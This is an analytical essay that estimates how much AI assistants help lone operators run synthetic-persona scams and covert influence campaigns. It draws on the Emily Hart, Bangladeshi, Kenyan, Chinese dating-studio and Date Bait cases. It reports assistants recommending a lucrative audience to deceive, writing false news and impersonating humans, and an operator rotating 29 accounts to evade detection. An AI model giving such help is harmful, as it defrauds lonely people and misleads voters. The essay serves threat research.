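# How much language model advice helps small-scale persona fraud and influence operations

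## What a lone persona operator does, and how uplift is measured

A synthetic persona is an invented person presented online as real, with pictures, a biography and a voice. One person can now produce all of this with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The assistant can write the biography and posts, help with the pictures, draft replies to admirers and, if asked, suggest whom to target. A medical student in India used Gemini to create "Emily Hart" for an American pro-Trump audience, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026). If an operator like this takes in a few thousand dollars, or wins a few thousand readers over to a political cause, how much of that would the same person have managed without the assistant?

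### Fraud, covert persuasion and labelled characters

Persona fraud is taking money from people who pay because they believe a synthetic persona is real. An influence operation tries to shift opinion or public debate while hiding who is behind it. Both can use the same invented woman and pictures, but fraud succeeds by getting money and an influence operation by changing opinions, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. A lone operator of either kind is one person or a very small group without the staff and budget of a state or company.

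Virtual influencers are a legal counterpart to persona fraud and influence operations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*, dates the modern kind to April 2016, when a computer-drawn character named Miquela began posting on Instagram. Early characters needed a 3D artist for every image. From 2023, generative models removed that expense, and a single operator can now do what once took a studio. The income comes from brand deals, subscriptions and affiliate links (commissions on products that followers buy). The Barcelona agency behind one such character, Aitana López, claims she has earned up to $11,000 in a month, but nobody has audited that figure. If customers will pay for a character they know is artificial, some of the money that an unlabelled persona earns may not depend on deception.

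Disclosure separates the legal business from the other two. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required operators to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Instagram asks operators to label AI-generated profiles. Viewers may still believe that a labelled character is real. Bradbury (2026), in *Man seeking love travels 2,000 km to meet an AI-generated woman*, describes a Brazilian bricklayer who sold his belongings and took a bus across the country to live with "Jéssica Fazendeira", an AI-generated farmer with more than 300,000 followers. The operator says that the character had declared herself to be AI, that her purpose was affiliate sales, and that nobody sent the man private messages. The man says that they had talked since 2020, but the operator says that the character dates from 2025. If the operator's account is right, the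 man mistook a labelled character for a real woman and suffered a serious loss, though he paid the persona nothing.

"Jessica Foster" is an AI-generated persona that combines political posts with paid content. She is presented as a blonde American soldier and appears in pictures beside Donald Trump. Her Instagram account gained over a million followers in about four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). The account carried no AI label, but it sent followers to Fanvue, a subscription site that labels such models as "generated or enhanced", so the label appeared only where followers paid. The operator is unknown and may not have cared about politics, but Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, warned that someone could use accounts like this for propaganda.

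### The operator's tasks in order

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into three stages: the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring an emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). A persona operator also has work to do before the ping and after the sting, and the assistant is more useful at some stages than at others.

The operator's first task is audience selection, or deciding which group of people to address. This calls for strategic advice, meaning guidance on what to do, such as which audience, persona, platform, price or timing to choose. Organised scam networks already select targets with some care, and OpenAI describes one that chose them by nationality, age, profession and hobby.

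The operator next designs the persona. Rijo describes a character brief with a name, an age, a city, a subject such as fitness or fashion, and a backstory. Help with deciding which traits will appeal to the chosen audience is strategic, while help with writing the backstory and producing the face is content generation. The operator then needs a steady supply of posts, pictures, captions and perhaps translations, which is almost entirely content generation. Recent image models help here because they keep the same face across hundreds of pictures and can place it next to real public figures.

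An assistant can suggest where and when to post material, but it cannot supply the established following or advertising budget that would help get it seen, and it does not control a platform's recommendations. OpenAI calls the distribution network an essential component of scams. In a Russian-linked influence operation that OpenAI disrupted, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI's investigators thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was the more likely explanation for the difference.

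The operator must then answer the people who respond. Most of this work is again content generation, and it is where an assistant saves the most typing time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio, an organised business and not a lone operator, whose 4,700 or more AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026. The studio still hired people to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, because customers wanted proof that a real person was there. A lone operator has to provide that proof personally or do without it.

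At the sting, a fraudster has to set a price, which strategic advice can help with, and needs a way to receive money, which advice can't provide. OnlyFans, a subscription site, removed the Jessica Foster account because the site requires creators to be verified human adults. An influence operator has no payment to collect at this stage. Any effect is in readers' minds, and the operator will rarely find out about it.

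Finally, the operator has to survive enforcement by platforms, payment firms and AI companies. Advice may help a little, but the operator mainly needs replacement accounts, money and patience. When a platform deletes an account, the operator loses its followers, and posting new content does not bring them back.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an operator achieves with AI and what the same operator would achieve without it. Observers see only the result with AI, so if an operator earns $5,000 from a persona built with an assistant, the press will report $5,000. If the operator would have earned $4,500 with stolen photographs and a phrasebook, the uplift is $500.

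An operator could plausibly have run a similar persona without AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in 2023 somebody used a real Trump supporter's pictures for a left-wing account designed to provoke anger, and that in 2024 others made European influencers appear to be Trump enthusiasts. Both cases used photographs of real women. Success with AI is therefore not evidence of uplift. Journalists and investigators also hear about the personas that became popular but seldom about the many that nobody followed. Failure with AI doesn't rule out uplift either, because the operator may have done even worse without it. Comparing operators who use AI with those who don't is not much help, since the two groups probably differ in skill, time and ambition.

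Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. An operator in the comparison group might have no AI at all, or might use it for pictures and text but make the strategic choices unaided. The second baseline isolates the value of the advice, and the uplift measured against it can be small even when the uplift against the first is large.

Anthropic's working definition of uplift is "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. The definition appears in their chapter on hacking, where those measures fit well because an intruder can break in faster, hit more victims and get further into each network. They fit a persona operator less well, because an operator can quickly produce a lot of material that nobody looks at. One man in rural Bangladesh, working to benefit a political party that had lost power, used Claude to produce at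 least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories. That is a large gain in volume for one person, but Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached anyone beyond the channels that carried it.

The evidence has further limits, most of which Anthropic admits. Anthropic can see an influence operation being drafted, but it depends on outside research to learn the effect once the operation goes live. Some figures come from the operators themselves. The dashboard of a commercial firm working on Malaysian politics showed engagement in the millions for one official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. OpenAI gives the same warning about a Cambodian romance scam that seemed, from the scammers' own messages, to make thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic also picked cases that were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to the ordinary operator. The "without AI" half of the comparison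 is the investigators' estimate of how much staff a job would otherwise have needed. That estimate may well be sound, but saving labour need not bring in more money or change more minds.

### The funnel

Marketers picture a sale as a funnel: many people see an offer, fewer respond, and fewer still pay. For persona fraud the arithmetic is

profit = people reached × conversion rate × value per convert − cost

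The conversion rate is the share of people reached who pay, and value per convert is the total each of them pays. Uplift in profit is the value of this whole expression with AI minus its value without AI.

The first three terms of the equation are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles revenue, and doubling two quadruples it. If hardly anyone sees the persona, a better conversion rate therefore adds almost no revenue. Cost is subtracted, so an operator who used to spend $300 on pictures and translation can gain at most $300 directly from getting them free.

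Savings can still help indirectly, by increasing the number of people reached. Approaching a person is worthwhile only when the conversion rate times the value per convert exceeds the cost of the approach, so as that cost falls, more people become worth approaching. Anthropic argues that this happens in hacking, where AI autonomy reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs but leaves potential payoffs "largely unchanged", which makes marginal targets viable. Humans still choose the targets and decide how to turn the results into money. Whether the same holds for personas is an open question, because a persona operator, unlike a hacker, needs targets to like the persona.

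The table shows which term each kind of help could move. It does not show how far.

| | People reached | Conversion rate | Value per convert | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Choice of platform and timing | An audience readier to pay | Pricing, choice of what to sell | Fewer failed attempts |
| Content generation | More posts, more languages | More convincing pictures and replies | Longer contact with each payer | Less time and money spent on production |
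| Neither | Existing followers, advertising budget, platform recommendations | Live proof of a real person | Access to payment services | Replacing lost accounts |

Advice can also raise one term while lowering another. For example, advice to target a narrow group may raise the conversion rate but reduce the number of people reached, so whether it helped depends on the product of the terms.

The equivalent for an influence operation is shorter:

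total opinion change = people reached × average opinion change

Researchers usually measure the average in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. It includes everyone reached, even people whose opinions did not change or moved the wrong way. This is a harder test than a fraudster faces, because a fraudster can make a living from one infatuated follower in a thousand, while one convert in a thousand would barely change the average opinion. Here too, strategic advice might improve either term by helping the operator find a larger or more persuadable audience, and content generation might do so by providing more material or better arguments.

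### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed opinions, so they measure how far its content spread. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at the research firm Graphika, proposed in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). He later explained it with examples in a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). The investigator counts the platforms that carry the operation's content and the communities that see it. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities as well as social media. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers.

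In Category One, the content stays in one community on one platform, like posts from a set of automated Twitter accounts that only repost each other. A partisan page with thousands of followers is also in Category One if its posts never spread beyond people who already agree. Category Two covers content that appears on several platforms but stays in its original community, and content that reaches several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 sites and forums but nearly always stayed in Category Two because real users ignored them. In Category Three, content reaches several communities on each of several platforms, as the QAnon conspiracy theory did for a time before the mainstream press covered it.

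From Category Four upward, the content has spread beyond social media. In 2017, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article. Category Five requires a celebrity or politician to amplify the material. Jeremy Corbyn did this as leader of the British opposition when he presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online. In Category Six, the operation directly affects policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of doing so. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged. A long campaign can move between categories, so Nimmo advises rating different moments separately.

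None of this measures whether people changed their minds. Nimmo deliberately uses the phrase "potential impact", and he writes that being seen "is not enough for success", though not being seen is a sign of failure. Brookings presented the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. In the persuasion formula, the scale relates only to the number of people reached, and only loosely, because it counts platforms and communities rather than people. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, with no sign of a wider audience. It put a Kenyan campaign, in which one user had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, in Category One.

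The scale is even less useful for persona fraud. A fraudster may do best by staying inside one community of people willing to pay, and might earn a good living that way while rating only Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits political operations that aim to go viral but is poorly suited to those that work through relationships and a place in a community. The paper proposes a broader framework that could also assess the uplift from AI.

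### Three views of what the assistant adds

One view is that AI helps mainly through strategic advice, because an operator who picks the right audience and persona gets more out of every later step. Another is that it helps mainly with content and labour, because it lets one person do the writing, illustrating and replying of several, whether or not it also helped choose the audience. The most sceptical view is that AI helps little in either way, because the hard part has always been getting strangers to notice a persona and then pay or change their minds.

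## The view that strategic advice makes the difference

People who hold this view think that novices usually fail because they lack judgement. They enter a crowded market with a character that appeals to no particular audience, and give up before learning what went wrong. An experienced marketer could have warned them, but a student with no money can't hire one. A general-purpose assistant gives passable advice of the same kind for free. Gadget Review's *MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Exposed as Indian Man* applies this view to the Indian medical student's persona, arguing that Gemini "served up the playbook" as well as the pictures.

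A reasonable economic argument supports this view. Image models let anyone generate an attractive face in seconds, which opens the business to everybody but gives no operator an advantage over rivals. Operators then differ mainly in which audience and character they choose, so on this account good advice about those choices determines who makes money.

### The Emily Hart account

The journalist Ej Dickson told the story of Emily Hart in WIRED on 21 April 2026. Her source was the student, whom she calls Sam. He gave a longer interview that August for the KQED podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*.

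Sam was 22 and in the final year of his degree. He wanted money for travel and for a possible move to the United States. He estimated a part-time job of four hours a day would pay about $100 a month. He had already tried online fitness coaching, dropshipping (selling goods that a supplier ships directly to the buyer), AI-made videos for YouTube, tutoring, and selling study notes. None of these worked, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* (2026).

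Then he saw an AI-generated blonde soldier on Instagram who posed with Donald Trump and had an enormous following, and he decided to make a similar persona. He started with an Indian version, but he told KQED that Gemini's image model made her look fake. He also concluded that Indian men would not spend as freely as Americans. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) describes an early failure with generic pictures of attractive women, which may be the same attempt.

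Sam asked Gemini what to do. "If you create a generic 'hot girl,' you're competing with a million other models," the response read. It recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche" as a "cheat code", on the grounds that conservatives, especially older American men, often have more disposable income and are more loyal. By Sam's account, Gemini also recommended giving the character a personality, so that followers would feel connected to her before he tried to sell them anything. It suggested a name for her and a profile as a nurse from Buffalo living in New York City.

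The Emily Hart account started posting in January 2026. Its posts showed her ice fishing, drinking beer and firing rifles, with captions attacking abortion, immigration and liberals. Sam called this "rage bait", because angry comments from liberals raised the account's visibility as much as admiring ones from conservatives. He earned money from political T-shirts and from Fanvue, the subscription site that also hosted Jessica Foster, where he sold explicit pictures made with another assistant, Grok. Instagram banned the account in February for "fraudulent" activity. The Facebook page was still up when WIRED published its article, but was apparently gone by the time The Independent published *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) a day or two later. Sam says he has given up AI influencers and gone back to his studies.

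Google did not deny that Gemini had given the advice. A spokesperson said in a statement printed in The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model* that the company designs Gemini to answer requests without conveying particular beliefs, and to give a range of viewpoints when asked for its opinion. The spokesperson added that the user in WIRED's examples had asked how to reach people with specific political beliefs, and that Gemini "responded accordingly".

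### What WIRED saw and what Sam claimed

WIRED saw a transcript of the chat with Gemini. Sam supplied it, so he could have left parts out, but Google responded to its contents without challenging the wording. The transcript is therefore fairly good evidence of the warning about generic models, the recommendation of a conservative niche and the reasons given for it. Journalists could also look at Emily's posts. Almost everything else, including the income, the hours and most of the audience figures, comes only from Sam.

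Outlets report very different follower counts, but the best estimate is that the Instagram account peaked at 10,000 to 15,000. WIRED reported more than 10,000 within a month. This roughly agrees with what Sam told KQED, that his first 1,000 followers took three weeks and the total reached 14,000 or 15,000 within another week. BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI* gives "millions of followers", which is almost certainly an error, perhaps from confusion with Jessica Foster, whose million-plus followers Latin Times correctly attributes to a separate account. ThePrint quotes a sceptic on X who counted only 3,800 followers and mocked the idea that such an account could earn thousands. Instagram had deleted the original account by then, so the sceptic was probably looking at the Facebook page or a copy.

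The view counts are harder to reconcile. Sam told WIRED that every reel (a short Instagram video) got three, five or ten million views. He told KQED that a post normally got 200 or 300, and that reels he had edited so that people would replay them got between 10,000 and 50,000. In the same interview he claimed 20 million views around the week when the account took off. Not every reel can have got millions of views if his usual audience was a few hundred, though a few may have done extremely well. Replays also make view counts a poor guide to reach, since one person can account for several views.

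Sam put his income at a few thousand dollars a month from subscriptions and shirts. None of these outlets reports seeing a payment record, and the OECD incident entry calls the income "significant" without giving a number. The claim is still plausible. If the average customer spent $20 a month, he would have needed 150 customers to make $3,000, which is 1% of 15,000 followers. With the sceptic's figure of 3,800 followers, about 4% would have had to pay.

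Sam's income is given as a monthly rate, but he may have had only a month or two of good income. Moneywise's *An Indian med student says he used AI* reports that the Instagram account lasted about a year, while the other sources date it from January to February. He says he worked 30 to 50 minutes a day, or 15 to 25 hours a month. If that is accurate, he still did far better than he would have in the part-time job.

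Some of this income may not have come from persona fraud, because Sam told KQED that he let paying subscribers know Emily was artificial and that many didn't care. Two or three wrote that they had already guessed but would support her because she supported Trump. Dickson, however, says that subscribers often asked whether Emily was real and then described their loneliness and their failing marriages, and she thinks Sam felt guilty about deceiving them.

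### How much the advice contributed

How much Gemini's advice was worth depends a good deal on who first thought of conservatives as the audience, and the published accounts disagree. Moneywise reports that Gemini came up with the options itself, which would mean that it supplied the idea. The Independent reports that Sam gave Gemini some options and Gemini picked the conservative one. If so, Gemini ranked ideas that Sam already had, which is still strategic advice but is worth less. Google's statement implies that Sam already had a political audience in mind when he asked. In that case, the audience selection was his own, and Gemini helped him with tailoring, which means changing a message to fit the people who receive it. The complete transcript would probably settle this, but WIRED has published only extracts.

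Sam could also have found the niche without help. The soldier he wanted to copy was posing with Trump before Sam asked for advice. Jessica Foster, who fits his description, had been posting since November, according to The Daily Beast. Dickson had been noticing AI-generated conservative women since Trump's election victory in 2024. Sam says that when Emily's profile was still fairly generic, the first four or five private messages all came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. An operator could have identified the audience from those messages alone.

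Supporters of the advice view have a decent answer to this. Sam had seen the soldier's success and still started with an Indian model, which suggests that he had noticed the pictures without working out why they sold. Gemini's explanation, that a generic model has too many competitors, pointed to a remedy. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies technology and democracy at the Brookings Institution, gave WIRED a similar explanation. Women aged 18 to 29 lean heavily liberal, so a young woman who loves Trump is rare and stands out, IBTimes UK reports. If she is right, Gemini's advice was sound, and it may have saved Sam weeks of trial and error.

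It is unclear how much the advice raised Sam's income, because so much else changed at about the same time. Sam himself decided to make the character American, based on American tipping habits. She acquired a name, a job, hobbies and many political opinions. The pictures probably improved too, since Sam found that Gemini drew Americans more convincingly than Indians, and some of the political accessories happened to hide mistakes in the images. He posted daily and adapted the replayed reels from an old TikTok trend. Any of these changes could have produced some of the growth, and there was no account with the same pictures but without the advice to compare with Emily's.

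No published report gives the date when Sam made Emily political, which would help explain the account's growth. The account took about three weeks to reach its first 1,000 followers and then grew very quickly. If Sam made the change at the end of those three weeks, the jump looks like an effect of the new audience. If Emily was political almost from the start, the same strategy had already produced three weeks of slow growth, and the jump more likely came from a reel that happened to become popular.

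Sam was also not quite the kind of novice that this view is about. He followed American politics, had grown up on American television and video games, and studied how Trump supporters talk online. Dickson thinks that only somebody with a real interest in American culture could have done it. An assistant's suggestion to target conservatives is more useful to someone who already knows their tastes and how they talk.

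Sam's case also reached the newspapers because he succeeded. Dickson found him while looking for AI-generated influencers with an audience. If a thousand other people got much the same answer from a chatbot and five succeeded by luck, any of those five could produce a transcript as impressive as Sam's.

### The liberal persona

Sam came close to running an experiment when he made a liberal counterpart to Emily, which flopped. He used much the same tools at about the same time, so his skill and the quality of the image model can't easily explain the difference in results. This is better evidence than the comparison with his earlier ventures, because fewer other things differed.

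KQED gives the fullest account. Once Emily had over 15,000 followers, Sam wondered whether there was another market and created a persona of a young woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posed with coffee in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Viewers called her "AI slop" and left, whereas Emily's viewers asked whether she was single. Sam's explanation is that liberals are cleverer and recognise AI images, while Trump supporters are "super dumb".

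The comparison is still rough. Dickson thought the liberal character generic and less developed than Emily, and Sam, who by then was busy with a successful account, may well have put only a tenth as much effort into her. She also faced more competition if Wirtschafter is right that young liberal women are common and young conservative ones rare. In that case, the result reflects supply more than anyone's intelligence. Liberals who came to argue with Emily made her more visible, and nobody reports conservatives doing the same for the liberal character. The comparison rests on one attempt on each side, both described by the man who made them, with no figures for the failed one.

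Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the choice of audience can decide whether a persona earns anything. This supports half of the advice view, and targeting experiments can test it with far larger samples. The other half is that Sam needed Gemini to make the choice, and the comparison gives no evidence for that. To test that, he would have had to run one persona on Gemini's advice and another on his own best guess.

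### Planning by organised operations

The Emily Hart case was about money. Models have also done some of the planning for influence operations, but neither of the two clearest examples involved a lone operator.

Anthropic described the earlier case in 2025. A business that sold influence as a service to political clients ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts. It used Claude to write in the accounts' voices, which was no longer unusual, and also to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though none of the content went viral.

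Timing counts as strategy, so the case does show a model making strategic decisions in a live operation. But most of these were small decisions that a junior employee could make, repeated for every account and post, and the business gained by not having to pay someone to make them. People made the larger choices, such as which clients to serve and what those clients wanted the public to believe. The case arguably supports the view that AI saves labour as much as the view that it supplies judgement.

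The 2026 case is closer to strategy in the ordinary sense. Anthropic found a set of Iranian accounts, which it labels GTG-34001, using Claude to draw up doctrine manuals and persona systems. A doctrine manual sets out how an organisation should conduct its campaigns, so a lone operator with no staff to instruct has little use for one. Organisations of this kind can also check a model's plan against their own experience and throw out the bad parts. A beginner lacks that experience, and so has more to gain from good advice but is less likely to notice when advice is bad. A well-written plan is also not evidence that the campaign went better because of it.

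### What would have to be true in general

For the advice view to hold beyond a few striking cases, operators left to themselves would have to choose noticeably worse than the assistant does. The point can be put as a simple formula:

expected gain from advice = (1 − p) × (profit from the advised choice − profit from the operator's own choice)

Here p is the chance that the operator would have made the advised choice anyway. Suppose a hypothetical operator can earn $3,000 from the advised audience and $200 from the one he might otherwise have picked. If there is an even chance that he would have found the better audience without advice, the advice is worth $1,400 on average. If he has just been admiring a rival who targets that audience, p might be 0.9, and the average value falls to $280. Sam's p was probably not low. Trials of AI business advice are a better guide to the typical value,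 because they compare people who received the advice with people who did not.

The formula also assumes that the advice is good. If an assistant sends some beginners to a worse audience than they would have chosen themselves, the second bracket is negative for them, and the average has to include those cases along with Sam's.

The advice would also have to stay useful after many people had received it. Gemini's objection to the generic model was that she had a million competitors, but an assistant that gives every user the same "cheat code" will soon make the niche it recommends just as crowded. This may already be happening. Joan Donovan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI has helped such accounts multiply because they are easy to create, endlessly customisable and a clear way to make money. Dickson thinks Sam did well partly because he started when there was less competition.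 An assistant could keep its advice useful by recommending a different niche to each new operator, but that is harder than repeating a tip that worked in January.

Influence operations have different requirements, which Emily did not meet. Gemini recommended conservatives because they were loyal and had money to spend, and Sam fed them opinions they already held. That approach makes sense for selling subscriptions but is unlikely to change anyone's mind. An influence operator needs people who are undecided, or at least persuadable, and who will pay attention to a stranger. Such people are harder to identify than fans of Donald Trump, and an assistant that can find loyal customers may not be able to find persuadable people.

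## The view that the gain lies in content and labour

Many operators already know whom to target but lack staff. A party activist knows which voters he wants to reach, and an experienced romance scammer knows who tends to pay. A sizeable campaign used to need writers, translators, illustrators and people to answer messages, and an operator without money had to do all of this alone or leave most of it undone. On this view, an assistant is valuable because it does this work for very little money, and an operator who never asks it for strategic advice still gets most of the benefit.

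*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) describes a common worry that language models would let propagandists mass-produce text at low cost. Anthropic has since found support for this idea in several influence operations that used Claude as a "newsdesk", to write or sub-edit within a routine that people had already set up. Its investigators think this let operators with few resources work on a much larger scale than they could have managed alone. Fraud may suit automation even better, because *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 145 insiders, found that 87% of the labour in romance-baiting scams is systematised conversation.

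### Two people working alone

The Bangladeshi man with the 1,500 headlines worked from Gaibandha, a northern district. His stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024 and whose activities are now banned, according to Manab Zamin's *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026). Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid him. He ran a program that repeatedly sent Claude the same request for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 picture descriptions. At three stories per request, his 300 stories came from about 100 requests, which also produced about 1,500 picture descriptions. Other software turned the results into narrated videos and queued them for upload.

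He rotated among 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection, so the number reflects how heavily he used the model, not how many voices the public heard. He had made the important choices himself, including the party, its enemies and the audience of rural supporters with limited literacy. He wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow, and Claude made up stories to fit.

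Writing the headlines and stories by hand would have taken him about 275 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, at two minutes a headline and 45 minutes a story. That is a lot for one man, but possible. False news is also quicker to write than true news, because nobody has to check it. The pictures would have been much harder, because he would have needed an illustrator or a large stock of other people's photographs. But Claude did not draw them. Anthropic thinks he probably took the descriptions to other companies' image models, so a good part of the saving in labour did not come from Claude.

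In the simpler Kenyan case, a single user ordered tweets in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The user supplied the topic, talking points, hashtags and sometimes draft tweets, and told Claude to make the results look like spontaneous remarks from ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic concluded that the user had decided the whole message before involving Claude, and that Claude was useful mainly for producing volume and an appearance of authenticity.

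The same user reused the cabinet minister template word for word to promote retail brands, so they were probably not getting any political strategy from the model. This makes the Kenyan case the clearest example of content generation without strategic advice.

It also shows how little labour AI can save. Writing fifty tweets at two minutes each takes less than two hours. The real saving may be larger, because making them sound like 50 different people is tedious, but a student could do it. The user also had an alternative to AI, since Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote a message, and influencers already have followers, although they cost more than Claude.

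Both operators appear to have worked alone, though the evidence is stronger for the Bangladeshi one. Anthropic attributes the Kenyan tweets to one actor but never established who it was. The retail work suggests that this actor was a freelance marketer or a very small agency, perhaps with a political client paying for the tweets.

Neither case includes a period without AI for comparison. *Generative propaganda* does, for a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found that the articles remained as persuasive as before. If AI mainly replaces labour, one would expect more output of the same quality. But the site was state-affiliated, and other things may have changed at the same time. The comparison also concerns the site's output, which is easier to increase than its readership.

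### Two businesses

The Chinese studio operated on a very different scale. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised to Americans as entirely human, and then to speak as the at least 4,700 personas on them. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic examined, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a chat worker can type one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 of them working every day to match that.

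The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many users one person could handle. With at least 25,000 users, the average user received at most 94 messages in the fortnight, or just under seven a day. At that pace, someone typing full time could keep up with about 70 users, and Sam, who ran Emily Hart in 30 to 50 minutes a day, could have kept up with about six. *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), makes this argument, pointing out that one person could once maintain very few relationships a day, whereas people now step in only when a user wants proof.

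The studio still needed many people to provide that proof. About a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to the gig workers who handled the video calls and follows. If that proportion also held for the workforce, 4,700 AI personas would imply more than 1,500 workers, though the actual number is unknown. Their typing was partly automated too, with a weaker model suggesting three replies for the worker to choose from. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow, so AI reduced the human work per user but did not eliminate it.

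"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for the Cambodian romance scam whose takings it could not verify. The scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which they paid to show to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist greeted anyone who clicked, then sent him to Telegram, where staff and automated replies continued the conversation. A human "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to make increasingly large payments.

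The scammers seem to have handled hundreds of targets at a time. One Indonesian speaker could have written the advertisements in an afternoon and carried on a few dozen of the conversations, but the rest took an organisation. Date Bait had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work. It also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, which a lone operator would not need.

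The scammers asked ChatGPT for advice, but OpenAI's examples are mostly about running an office. They wanted help with their website, their accounts and connecting their software to OpenAI's models, and one person who gave his occupation as "scammer" asked about tax. OpenAI reports no requests for help choosing whom to defraud. This fits the labour view, but OpenAI published only a selection of what it found, so there may have been such requests.

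The scam's takings per victim are uncertain. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. Anyone using OpenAI's figure to estimate profits would overstate this payment about tenfold.

### What a lone operator could copy

Conversation and translation carry over most easily to small operations, since lone operators can use the same models as a business and pay only for the messages they need. Some operators don't even have to set up the software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that wrote emotionally sensitive replies in several languages and had more than 10,000 users a month. Some of those users may well have worked for organised groups, and Anthropic gives no figures for their earnings. But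 the bot shows that small operators can rent the kind of chat labour that the dating studio built for itself.

The gain from this could be proportionally larger for a lone operator than for a business. A scam company can hire people to chat, so automating the chat mainly saves their wages. A lone operator can't hire anyone, so automation lets them have more conversations. Similarly, a company targeting Indonesians can employ Indonesian speakers, whereas a lone operator who speaks no Indonesian would, without AI, have to give up on those targets or rely on a much clumsier translation.

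The human parts of these businesses are harder to copy, especially the video calls. The studio sometimes used recorded video when no worker was available, but it evidently thought real people were worth paying for. The need for human mentors in Date Bait is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't explain why people handled that stage. It may have been out of habit, or because a clumsy message at that point could lose a large payment. If the second explanation is right, a lone operator could let a model handle the early chat and use the time saved on the few people who are close to paying.

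A lone operator also lacks the businesses' means of finding people to talk to. The studio had its own apps, and Date Bait bought advertisements.

### Volume without an audience

The obvious objection to the labour view is that extra material is worth very little if nobody sees it. When an operator posts in public, the 300th story goes to much the same followers as the first, and some of them will have stopped reading by then. Neither of the two lone operators is known to have found a wider audience. Anthropic says most of the influence content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement.

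Content that is easy to produce also attracts competitors. In Dhaka Tribune's *Bangla Fact* (2025), a government-backed fact-checking agency reports that 68% of the AI-made political content it analysed between July and September 2025 was about the Awami League, and that most of this content was favourable to the party. A man producing more favourable content was adding to an already large supply.

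An operator who already has followers is in a better position. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* describes Uttorbongo Television, a Bangladeshi page that began posting AI-style political clips in December 2025. Dismislab, a group that investigates misinformation, traced the page back to 2021 and found that it had used three other names. It had seven administrators and more than 90,000 followers when Dismislab examined it. Many of those followers probably arrived before the clips did, in which case AI supplied material to a page that already had much of its audience.

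Supporters of the labour view can respond that an extra reply in a private conversation is less likely to be wasted than an extra post, because a person who has just written to a persona will almost certainly read the answer. On the dating apps, extra replies could even earn money directly, since users had an allowance of messages and bought coins to refill it.

This is a good reply, but it applies only to operators who receive more messages than they can answer:

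conversations held = the smaller of (people who get in touch, people the operator can answer)

Suppose an operator can keep up with 20 conversations by hand. If 15 people get in touch, an assistant saves the operator time but adds no conversations. If 200 people get in touch, it makes up to 180 more conversations possible. How much money those bring in depends on how many of the extra people pay. The studio and Date Bait were both in the second position because they could attract a steady supply of people. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement with Date Bait. A lone persona that suddenly becomes popular may also be in that position, but most new personas probably receive too few messages for typing speed to matter.

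The reply is weaker for influence operations, which have to persuade far more people than a fraudster does. The studio's 25,000 users would be only about 0.1% of Kenya's more than 20 million registered voters, and not all of those users would change their opinions. Private conversation might matter more in a close local election, where a few hundred votes can decide the result. There is no sign that either lone operator tried private conversation, since both used Claude to write material for public posting.

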